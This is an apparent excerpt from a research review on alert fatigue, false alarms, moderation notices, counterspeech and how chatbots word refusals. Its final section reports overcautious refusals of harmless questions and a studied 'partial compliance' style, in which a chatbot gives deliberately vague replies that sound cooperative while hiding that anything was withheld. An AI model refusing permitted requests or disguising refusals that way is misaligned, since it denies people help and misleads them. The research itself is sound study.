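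Clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The rate was almost the same, 98.5%, when the recorded allergy was life-threatening.

Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. The patient may have taken the drug for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which experts judged whether overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another, and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts alone. An override rate can't show whether clinicians have stopped reading the alerts or are reading them and rightly disagreeing. Data on patient outcomes would help, but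 only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at outcomes.

Hospital researchers call the problem "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two explanations. One is overload, where clinicians get so much information, much of it useless, that they can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, another name for habituation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to tell them apart using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

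Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, for example from 20 reminders in 100 to 18. It fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, which would take 20 down to 14. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

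Clinicians may override repeated reminders out of habituation, but also because the repeats are often useless. If a patient has already told her doctor that she doesn't want a flu vaccine, a reminder at her next visit gives the doctor no new information. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. Many may have been sticking to a decision. Ancker and colleagues couldn't read all of the more than one million alerts to see which were informative, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Their main result therefore can't show whether clinicians were reacting to the repetition or to the lack of new information.

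Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether familiarity alone makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders. The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, each used for at least six months. Clinicians saw the same reminder many times, but often about a new patient, so it could be familiar and still be useful. If familiarity alone were the problem, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. That happened with only one of the six, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because as the season went on, more of them had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

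On this evidence, irrelevance does more harm than familiarity. But there were only six reminders, and they were added to thousands of others in the same system. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, the clinicians may have been used to these reminders before they saw them, leaving little room for a further decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the number of alerts might have hidden an effect. They also cite a randomised trial with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

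Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed such alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained, about twice the average implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' figure. The practices may have differed in other ways, so the screening may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers judged about two-thirds of a sample of the overrides appropriate, which suggests that many more alerts could have been removed.

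Clinicians' accounts suggest that the timing of an alert matters too. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and dismissing a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. The prompt arrived while the clinician was busy with something else, though nothing was wrong with its content or wording. Another participant explained that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there." A questionnaire about tiredness would make that hospital's alerts appear to work well, even though its staff had stopped expecting anything from them.

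### False alarms and the loss of belief

False alarms, unlike mere repetition, give people a reason to doubt the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, using a game about salting a town's roads. In each round, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computerised decision aid. They could pay to salt the roads, or leave them unsalted and risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

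False alarms made people less willing to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a moderate effect among 354 participants. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of people's decisions, so forecasters might gain little by eliminating only a few false alarms.

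People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was either very high or very low. The second result is understandable, because a good warning system should produce some false alarms. In versions of this game, salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000. Salting is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six, the point at which the average loss from not salting is $1,000. If the chance is 20%, the aid should recommend salt, even though the salt will turn out to be unnecessary on four nights out of five. An aid that avoided these false alarms would fail to recommend salt on nights when the town ought to use it.

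A warning can therefore be good advice and still look wrong most of the time. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. Someone who reads that there is a 20% chance of a freeze has less reason to feel misled by a mild night than someone who is only told to salt the roads.

Explaining the advice doesn't seem to be a good substitute for giving the probability. In another experiment with the salting game, some students also learned how the aid calculated its recommendations, and others learned why following them would benefit them in the long run. Neither group trusted the forecasts more or made better decisions than students who got only the advice. Even a true and clear explanation may not give people what they need to judge a particular night.

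Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States. Those who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate tended to trust the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. The survey measured trust directly, which the browser and hospital studies don't. It can't show by itself that false alarms caused the distrust, because people who already distrust an agency may remember its mistakes better. People may also act differently in a tornado than they say they would.

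Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm had repeatedly gone off falsely. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time it sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said that another alarm would still have given her a rush of panic, but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. Unlike the app-store students, she hadn't habituated to the warning, because it still frightened her, but she no longer believed it.

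### Cigarette packs and tiredness with a subject

European Union law requires cigarette manufacturers to change the photographs in their pack warnings each year, rotating through three sets. Like the changing security warnings, this varies what people see first and keeps the approved text the same. A smoker who takes out 20 cigarettes a day handles the pack far more often than the students saw a permission warning, so habituation is a reasonable concern.

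The benefit of rotating the photographs is harder to measure. When they change on every pack in a country at once, no comparison group still sees the old ones. Cigarette taxes or advertising rules may also change in the same year. A good test would randomly assign smokers to packs with fixed or rotating photographs and follow them for months. It would also have to measure separately whether they noticed the warning, were tired of it, and believed it.

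Surveys should ask about tiredness separately because people can tire of a whole subject. Researchers use the term "message fatigue" for the weariness people feel after long exposure to messages on one topic, such as smoking. Their questionnaires ask whether people have heard enough about the topic and whether the messages seem repetitive, draining or dull. People can score high on all of these and still think that smoking causes cancer.

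New phrasing may do little for this kind of fatigue, since a reworded message about smoking is still about smoking. Sending fewer messages is a more obvious remedy. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Poor recall could result from overload as easily as from weariness, but sending fewer messages would address either.

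### When new wording would help

An organisation can ask people what they remember about a warning to find out whether they are overlooking it or have stopped trusting it. If they can't remember seeing it, they probably aren't paying attention to it. If they remember it well and describe times it was wrong, a new design is unlikely to restore their trust.

When people have stopped noticing a message, the browser research suggests that they need to see a difference before they start reading. A different opening, length or layout might achieve this without changing the phone number or the instruction, but new phrasing deep in a paragraph won't. This is an inference, because the experiments used colour, symbols and movement, and none compared one phrasing with another.

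When a warning is irrelevant or usually wrong, the rule that triggers it needs to change. Rewording a vaccine reminder doesn't make it more useful for a patient who has already refused the vaccine, and the same would be true of a chatbot's refusals to answer harmless questions. Where false alarms are unavoidable, as in weather forecasting, stating how likely the danger is can help because it gives people new information, which a paraphrase of the original warning wouldn't.

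Varying the design of a warning that is often wrong might even do harm. People who have tuned out an alarm don't count the false alarms. If a new design makes them notice it every time, they will notice each false alarm too, and may stop believing the warning sooner. The salting and app-store experiments didn't test this, since neither varied both the design of a warning and how often it was wrong. But the resident of Carnation already felt panic at the thought of the alarm, and making it more striking would have given her no reason to believe it.

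## Notices and warnings from social media platforms

A notice that a platform has removed someone's post gives the platform's judgement of that person's behaviour, and the person often disagrees. This makes the notice harder to check than a frost warning, which people can compare with the next morning's weather. Researchers therefore mostly ask whether people think the decision was fair. They also look at what people do next, such as posting again, breaking the rules again or leaving the platform.

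Much of this research is observational. Moderators decide who gets an explanation and how to word it, and researchers compare the outcomes afterwards. A few experiments have assigned the wording at random, and their results don't always match the observational ones.

### From post to appeal

Reddit has more than a million communities, called subreddits, and volunteer moderators run each one under its own rules. If a subreddit allows questions only in one designated thread, a moderator may remove a question posted elsewhere, or a tool such as AutoModerator may catch it because it matches a pattern the moderators have set. The largest platforms rely on classifiers, databases of known banned material, and paid contractors. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that these contractors have detailed guidelines and very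 little time for each post.

People whose posts are removed may never find out. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) explains that Reddit didn't automatically notify people of removals, and most communities chose not to either. A removed post stayed visible on its author's own profile page, so the author could easily miss that it was gone everywhere else.

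Moderators who did explain a removal could comment under the post, send a private message, or attach a short tag called a flair. They often used pre-written text, whether they sent it themselves or set up a tool to send it, so a notice from a human moderator can be just as scripted as one from a bot. A template with a few blanks can hold everything a complete notice would include: which post was removed, which rule it broke, whether the poster can fix it, and how to appeal.

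The last step is the appeal, in which the poster asks the moderators to reconsider. One person in the survey by Jhaver and colleagues wrote politely to ask how to repost, and got a one-sentence answer that didn't explain the problem. According to Georgia Tech, Jhaver thinks users should get clear rules, a notice with a reason, and an appropriate response if they appeal. Jhaver also wondered whether it is fair to expect volunteers to do the explaining, though templates make that much less work.

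### Procedural justice

People judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker treated them, and they will often accept an unwelcome result if they consider the process fair. Much of the research on this, known as procedural justice, comes from Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology. In Tyler's account, as Pan and colleagues summarise it, an authority gains legitimacy through fair procedures, good decisions, good treatment of people and trustworthy motives. When people see an authority as legitimate, they accept its right to decide, and they comply and cooperate more even when a decision goes against them. For example, when the US Supreme Court settled the contested 2000 presidential election in Bush v. Gore, compliance was swift and the Court's standing did not measurably suffer.

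This kind of carry-over is helpful because goodwill from earlier treatment makes people more tolerant of a later decision. A platform that treats people badly presumably has less goodwill when it next removes something.

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, write that a process seems fair when it involves the people affected, meets ethical standards, treats cases impartially and consistently, and allows mistakes to be corrected. They distinguish this procedural fairness from outcome fairness, which is whether the result itself is just. For example, a user could agree that a post deserved removal but still object that nobody told them.

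According to procedural justice theory, silent removal should be the worst option, and people should respond better to a notice that gives a reason and a way to appeal. The theory is less clear about fixed wording. Sending everyone the same text is consistent, which the theory favours. But a stock notice gives no sign that anyone considered the particular post, and without an appeal it gives the poster no say. The theory therefore predicts that templates will fail if they leave out the reason or the appeal, but not that templates will fail in general.

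Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users a series of posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. They randomly varied the decision and whether it supposedly came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. So even an excellent notice will leave many people unhappy if they think their post should have stayed up.

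### Reddit users a few hours after a removal

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed people soon after moderators removed their posts. The researchers' software collected posts less than 12 hours old, waited three hours for moderators to act, and then messaged people whose posts had been taken down. About 8% responded, and 907 responses were usable. Of these respondents, 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers wrote to them.

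Only 24% agreed that the removal was fair, and 60% disagreed. When they described the experience in their own words, 37% mentioned not understanding why their post was removed, and 29% expressed frustration. Some didn't object to the decision. One person wrote, "The removal is ok, doesn't bother me," but objected to not being informed.

The 40% who said they had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, and slightly more willing to post in the same community again. Explanations that told people something new, as they did for 64% of recipients, were associated with higher fairness ratings. Half thought the explanation came from a bot, a fifth thought it came from a human, and the rest weren't sure. Which one they believed made no detectable difference. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that this may be because both kinds of explanation often used similar general text.

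In the survey, people who had noticed that a community had rules rated the removal as slightly fairer, but among them, those who had read the rules before posting rated it as less fair. The survey's abstract reports the opposite, linking reading the guidelines with seeing the removal as fair. The lower ratings make sense if these people had tried to follow the rules and believed they had succeeded. Several complained that the rules were vague or that moderators applied them arbitrarily. A notice that only refers such people back to the rules would give them no new information.

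These results can't establish that explanations made removals seem fairer, because moderators chose when to give them. A moderator may find it easier to explain a removal when the post plainly broke a clear rule, and such a removal would seem fairer even without an explanation. Communities that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways.

The survey didn't measure trust, but some of the comments were related to it. People who received no reason often made one up, and some decided that the moderators were politically biased. One man who had received no notice wrote that he "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions." He was questioning the moderators' integrity, and even a dull template that named the rule might have given him a less damaging explanation.

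### What people do after an explanation

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied behaviour instead of opinions, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. People who received an explanation for a post's removal had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

A separate study, *Balancing Acts*, followed about 10,000 Reddit users across 40 communities. Content removal was associated with fewer later violations and better-received posts, and UF Warrington College of Business reports that these effects were stronger when users got explanations. Explanations may also affect other users. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), users in two large communities who had seen an explanation of why someone else's content was removed went on to post more than similar users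 who hadn't.

All three studies are observational, so they share the survey's main weakness. Violations might also have fallen because the people most likely to break the rules stopped posting there, rather than because they learned anything. Still, the studies' findings are consistent, and none suggests that an explanation from a bot does less good than one from a person.

Some people who run online communities have concluded that the reason given matters more than fresh wording. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on the website of the forum software Discourse, one participant argued for giving reasons that people could act on, "even (especially) if they're just canned explanations selected from a drop down." Another thought that "inappropriate", one of the reasons Discourse already gave, was too vague to help anyone. These are opinions, but a fixed sentence such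 as "Questions belong in the weekly thread" does tell the poster what to do next, unlike the equally scripted "Your post was inappropriate."

### An experiment with reasons and links

Gonçalves and colleagues tested explanations in a randomised experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a social media post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it for breaching the platform's guidelines. The moderator was either a human employee (called John in the American version) or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice came in one of three versions:

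- No explanation beyond the statement that the post broke the guidelines.
- The same statement with a working link to the guidelines.
- A specific reason, either profanity or hate speech.

Participants then rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales. The trust questions included whether the moderator was honest when evaluating posts. The table shows how the link and the specific reason changed these ratings for a post containing profanity, compared with no explanation. The figures for human moderators are sums of effects that the researchers report.

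| Notice | Outcome fairness | Trust | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, from the algorithm | −0.28 | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Link, from a human | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| Specific reason, from the algorithm | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| Specific reason, from a human | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.74 |

When an algorithm had removed the post, adding a link to the guidelines lowered both trust and the perceived fairness of the outcome, though only by about a quarter of a point. Participants were assigned at random, so the link caused these drops. The drop in perceived fairness largely disappeared when the moderator was human. Trust followed the same pattern, but its difference between human and algorithmic moderators could be due to chance.

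All three notices were scripted, and one did worse than another because of its content, so the result isn't evidence that fixed wording lowers trust. Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that people expect algorithms to personalise things, and that a link to general guidelines disappoints them. The link may instead have seemed like a brush-off, because it suggested that an explanation existed but left readers to find it. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

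The specific reason made the process seem more transparent but had no clear effect on how fair it seemed, which seems to conflict with the Reddit survey. But the participants in the experiment had just read somebody else's offensive post, so they hardly needed to be told what was wrong with it. Most of the Reddit users had unexpectedly lost a post of their own. A reason probably helps most when the reader can't guess it, which fits the survey's finding about new information. The same may be true when a chatbot explains a refusal.

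Wording also mattered less than the offence. Participants rated removing hate speech almost a point fairer than removing profanity, a difference more than three times the effect of the link. Facebook funded the research through an unrestricted gift but had no part in carrying it out.

### Bots, team accounts and individual moderators

The largest study of removal notices covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, sorted the senders by username into bots, shared accounts for a whole moderation team, and personal accounts. They then gave each of the 9.3 million recipients three scores between 0 and 1 for what happened next:

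- Self-censorship was high if the person's posting fell much more sharply than is normal on Reddit.
- Resistance was high if moderators kept acting against the person's later posts.
- Compliance was high if neither of these happened.

Messages from bots had the best results. People who heard from a bot averaged 0.078 higher on compliance than those who heard from a team account, and 0.045 higher than those who heard from a personal account. The differences in self-censorship were larger, with the bot group averaging 0.085 lower than the team-account group and 0.072 lower than the personal-account group. Differences in resistance were too small to interpret because hardly anyone in any group kept breaking the rules.

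The earlier study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found no significant difference in later removals between people who heard from a human and those who heard from a bot. Zhou and colleagues found the same for a similar measure, which they call resistance, but also found that people who heard from a bot were less likely to stop posting afterwards.

Bots did not do worst, as they should have if fixed wording alone drove people away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice less personally because it seems to enforce a rule without judging anyone. Team accounts may do badly because they are neither a person users could reason with nor a machine that treats everyone alike. These explanations are plausible, but nobody asked the users how they felt.

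Another, simpler explanation is that moderators probably leave obvious cases, such as a missing tag in a title, to bots and handle the serious ones themselves. People who forget a tag have less reason to leave than people accused of harassment. The bots' advantage persisted within each broad category of violation, which counts against this explanation. But a category such as "harmful or illegal content" ranges from crude jokes to threats, and bots and moderators may have handled different parts of it.

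Zhou and colleagues also used software to analyse the language of the notices. People resisted less when notices were warm and positive, or when they used the language of cause and effect. They resisted more when notices were longer and more elaborate. People whom the notice addressed directly were less likely to withdraw but more likely to keep breaking the rules.

Longer notices were associated with more resistance, and the association was more than four times as steep for harmful or illegal content as for problems with a user's account. When a post had broken a formatting rule, detailed reasoning was associated with less resistance. That seems sensible, since instructions are useful for reformatting a title, but someone who has posted a slur may see a long explanation as a lecture. For serious violations, Zhou and colleagues recommend short notices that appeal to the good of the community.

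That advice needs to be tested in an experiment, because moderators choose their words to suit the person they are writing to. They may write the longest notices to people who are already arguing with them, in which case the resistance would explain the length. Most of the language effects also concern resistance, which was close to zero for nearly everyone.

### The European duty to give reasons

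In the European Union, platforms no longer have a free choice about whether to explain a removal. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict a user's content. The statement has to cover:

- what the restriction is, and where and for how long it applies;
- the facts behind the decision;
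- whether the platform used automated tools to find the content or decide about it;
- which law or term of service the content broke, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

This list closely matches the principles of procedural justice. A notice that only linked to the guidelines, like the one that lowered trust in the three-country experiment, would not satisfy them.

Platforms above a certain size must also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *The DSA's Transparency Database*, by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, analyses the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 41 every second. No platform could have people write individual explanations at that rate, so nearly all must be templates or machine-written.

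Trujillo and colleagues found that the platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the records were inconsistent. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much they reveal. Platforms fill in much of each record by choosing from fixed categories, and the form lets them paste the same sentence into the free-text fields every time. A statement can therefore be complete but give the user very little information about their own post.

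Both studies describe how platforms fill in the form, but not whether users understood the statements, thought them fair or trusted the platform less because of them. The database would be a good starting point for studying these reactions, because it shows which platforms give precise reasons and which give vague ones. Researchers would still need to ask the recipients, ideally after a platform had varied the statements at random.

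### Warning people before a suspension

A platform can also warn people instead of banning them. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 American social media users to rate the fairness of moderators' decisions. When a moderator had removed a racist or sexist post, participants rated the decision at about 4.2 out of 5 if the moderator had also warned the author, and about 3.7 if the moderator had banned them. For posts related to terrorism, bans scored slightly higher than warnings. The participants were judging other people's punishments, so these ratings don't show whether a warning would change what anyone posts.

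Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested suspension warnings in a 2020 field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Short of Suspension*. They found 27 accounts that Twitter had recently suspended, and 4,327 of their followers who used hateful words in at least 3% of their own tweets. They randomly assigned each follower to receive one of six fixed warnings or none. The researchers sent the warnings as public tweets from small accounts they had set up, telling each follower that someone they followed had been suspended, probably for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

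Over the following week, the warnings cut the share of hateful tweets by a tenth, or 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%. The average participant posted about 58 tweets a week, so the warnings prevented roughly one hateful tweet for every two or three people warned. That is a respectable result for a single scripted tweet from a stranger with no more than 100 followers.

However, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that the effect had faded a month later. Repeated warnings might prolong the effect, but people might also stop paying attention to them, as the students in the app-store experiment did with permission warnings. Yildirim and colleagues sent each person only one warning, so they couldn't test this.

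The experiment compared six versions of the warning to find out which wording worked best. The most successful was a polite one that began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension, and it reduced hateful language by 15 to 20%. This fits the theory, since acknowledging someone's freedom is a standard way to avoid reactance. But the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment confirmed none of the researchers' predictions about which wording would do better. It therefore provides good evidence for sending a warning but only weak evidence about how to phrase it.

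None of the warnings backfired by making people more hateful. Yildirim and colleagues caution that a warning from Twitter itself might have a different effect. Twitter can carry out the threat, so people might take its warning more seriously or resent it more.

### Generic replies and replies fitted to the post

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested whether a reply fitted to a person's own post works better than a generic one. Counterspeech means replying to a hateful post to challenge it or make its author reconsider. The researchers randomly assigned 2,664 people who had posted something hateful on X (formerly Twitter) to receive a generic reply written in advance, a reply that a language model had fitted to their post, or no reply. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences.

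The generic warning reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not, and there were signs that they made things worse. This is the clearest case so far of a script outperforming a tailored message, and the randomised experiment measured real behaviour. It doesn't show that generic wording works better in general, because the only successful reply was a generic one that warned of consequences. The earlier Twitter experiment used the same type of warning.

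Two other studies seem to contradict this result. Cima and Cresci (2024), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, had a language model write replies using information about the conversation and the person who posted. People recruited online judged the best of these replies to be more adequate and more persuasive than generic ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) also used a crowdsourced experiment and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

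The contradiction mostly disappears once we consider that the raters hadn't written the hateful posts, so nobody was telling them off. They may well have been right that a tailored reply makes a better argument, but someone who posts hate may not want to hear a better argument. Tailored health messages also looked more effective in ratings than they did when researchers measured behaviour. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, similarly warns that findings depend heavily on how a study measures success. Some studies found that counterspeech reduced hate, and others that it encouraged more.

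Both results could hold at once on a real platform, since a tailored reply might annoy the person it answers but impress others reading the exchange. An organisation would then have to decide which audience it wanted to reach.

There are several possible reasons why fitted replies might do worse with the authors themselves:

- They give the author something to argue with. Someone who reads that their claim about immigrants is unfair can defend the claim, but there is less to say in answer to a reminder that hateful posts can lead to suspension.
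- They show that a stranger has read the post closely and disapproves of it. This could feel more like a personal attack, which is also how Zhou and colleagues explain why Reddit users respond worse to human moderators than to bots.
- They may bury the warning. A model that discusses the post first may take several sentences to reach the consequences, if it states them clearly at all.
- They may sound insincere. Some people found the polite chatbot's health advice canned, and sympathy from an apparent machine could be especially grating.

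The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of reply differed in more than whether they were tailored to the user's post. A language model wrote one and the researchers prepared the other in advance, so length, tone and clarity may also have differed. The models of 2024 were also weaker than today's. A follow-up could add a group that receives model-written replies tailored to someone else's post on the same subject. If those replies also failed, the problem would be how the model writes, whereas if they worked, the problem would be the tailoring. The researchers could also end every reply with the same sentence about suspension, so that nobody missed the warning because of the text around it.

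## Experiments on how a chatbot words a refusal

A chatbot's refusal denies people something they have just asked for, unlike a removal notice, which reaches them after they have posted something. They may dislike the refusal because of its wording, or simply because they still don't have an answer. Most experiments on refusals compare replies that differ in both respects, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed.

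### One request, five replies

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to find out who owns a phone number. They may be getting nuisance calls, or they may be trying to trace a former partner who has cut off contact. Zheng and colleagues divide the possible replies into five types, which for this request might look like this:

- Direct refusal: "I can't answer that."
- Refusal with a reason: "I can't help with that, because naming the owner of a private number could put them at risk."
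- Redirection: "I can't help you identify the owner, but I can explain how to block a number or report nuisance calls."
- Partial compliance: "Phone companies keep records of who holds each number, and some of that information ends up in directories. How much you can find depends on the type of number and the country."
- Full compliance: "Search for the number in quotation marks. If that finds nothing, try a reverse-lookup directory, which matches numbers to names. Your phone company may also be able to trace nuisance calls."

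Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that doesn't explicitly refuse, and they count it as a refusal. They designed these replies to be accurate and sound cooperative, but to contain nothing the person could act on and no acknowledgment that anything was left out.

### What refusals contain

Zappavigna (2025) studied the language of chatbot refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that they tended to open with an apology and then moralize, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

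Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and analysed the 3,200 results. They started from the idea that a refusal threatens a person's "face", the self-image they want others to accept. People usually soften a refusal by apologising, hedging, or explaining themselves before they say no. The reason given for a refusal also affects who seems to be at fault. The table shows how often the models gave each kind of reason when they refused, with invented examples for the phone-number request.

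| Reason given | Example | Who seems to be at fault | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "That could be used to harass someone." | The person asking | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | Unclear | 23% |
| Company rules | "My guidelines don't allow me to identify people." | The company | 6% |
| Lack of ability | "I don't have access to phone records." | The chatbot | 1% |

The models did little to soften their refusals. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, only 3% began with an explanation, and none contained a hedge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. But the models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals, and gave some other substantive help in 39%.

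The typical stock refusal has also changed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and often used something close to a template. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Newer refusals are more likely to include a reason, but that reason is also more likely to imply that the user did something wrong.

When asked where to stab a person to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues suggest that such concern can feel like an accusation, because it treats the request as a sign of illness. The models' refusals were gentlest when a request concerned suicide or self-harm, but about 40% of those refusals still included a negative judgment of the request.

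Li and colleagues studied only the replies, so they can't show that anyone felt blamed. An automated classifier had also rated all 200 of their requests unsafe. If someone asks where to stab a person, it is fair to tell them that stabbing people is wrong. Implied blame is a bigger problem when a chatbot mistakes an innocent request for a dangerous one, and this collection wasn't designed to include innocent requests.

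### Brief refusals and longer ones

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how people react to four styles of refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and a diverting one. They compared the styles in two studies, since a chatbot may refuse a request because it lacks the technical ability or because a policy forbids it.

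Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. Diverting replies are close to what Zheng and colleagues call redirection, so people may have liked them because they offered some help. The brief denials gave no reason or help, and they were short by design. The result is good evidence against refusing with only a few words, but it doesn't show which of these shortcomings people minded most.

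### An experiment with 480 people

Zheng and colleagues borrowed three of their reply types from Wester and colleagues, added partial compliance, and varied the user's motive. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person used four chatbots, which dealt with offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, and privacy.

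Participants made two requests to each chatbot, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to offend people. The chatbot fully answered one request and refused the other, so over eight exchanges each participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

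After each exchange, participants rated the reply on seven-point scales. The questions covered helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration, willingness to use the chatbot again, and whether the chatbot had handled the ethics of the request appropriately. This produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

Participants rated every kind of refusal below a full answer, and they rated direct refusals lowest. Partial compliance lowered each positive rating, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Redirections and refusals that gave a reason fell in between. Giving a reason worked slightly better than redirecting, particularly for transparency.

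The assigned motive made very little difference overall. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone malicious. Zheng and colleagues find this concerning, but it does not show that people want chatbots to help with real crimes. The researchers worded the requests neutrally and checked that none of the replies contained anything harmful, so complying with a malicious request might mean sharing some well-known jokes. The helpfulness question also asked how well the reply served the assigned motive, so a participant who took the malicious role seriously would naturally give a full answer a high score.

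Participants assigned a malicious motive reacted worse to being refused than those assigned an innocent one, and the difference was especially large for partial compliance. Both groups still rated partial compliance the best type of refusal. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, so some may have rated the reply from their own point of view.

The strongest predictor of the ratings was whether the reply matched what the participant expected. Zheng and colleagues conclude that companies should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of trying to detect users' intent. But participants reported their expectations and their satisfaction in the same survey, after reading the reply, so liking a reply may have led some people to say they had expected it. The researchers accept that detecting intent would still be valuable because it would direct refusals at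 the right people.

The experiment can't separate the effect of scripted wording from other differences between the responses. "I can't answer that" is short, gives no reason, offers no help, and would fit any request. Partial compliance is longer, stays on the subject, and gives the reader some information. Any of these differences could explain its better ratings. Participants also saw each kind of refusal only once, so they couldn't notice repeated wording. A test of scripting alone would compare two refusals with the same length, reason, and help, one with fixed wording and one written for the request.

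### Which refusals models use

Zheng and colleagues also examined how nine language models refuse by default. They sent the models requests with no stated motive, an innocent motive or a malicious one, and had GPT-4o sort the replies into the five types. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to use redirection. Most models' replies varied with the motive, but they seldom used partial compliance, which was the rarest type of refusal when the motive was malicious.

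These models date from 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues tested several newer ones and found that only 4% of replies partly complied. But they defined partial compliance differently, as a reply that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, which the vague reply about phone records does not. In 39% of refusals, the models gave other help, which is closer to redirection.

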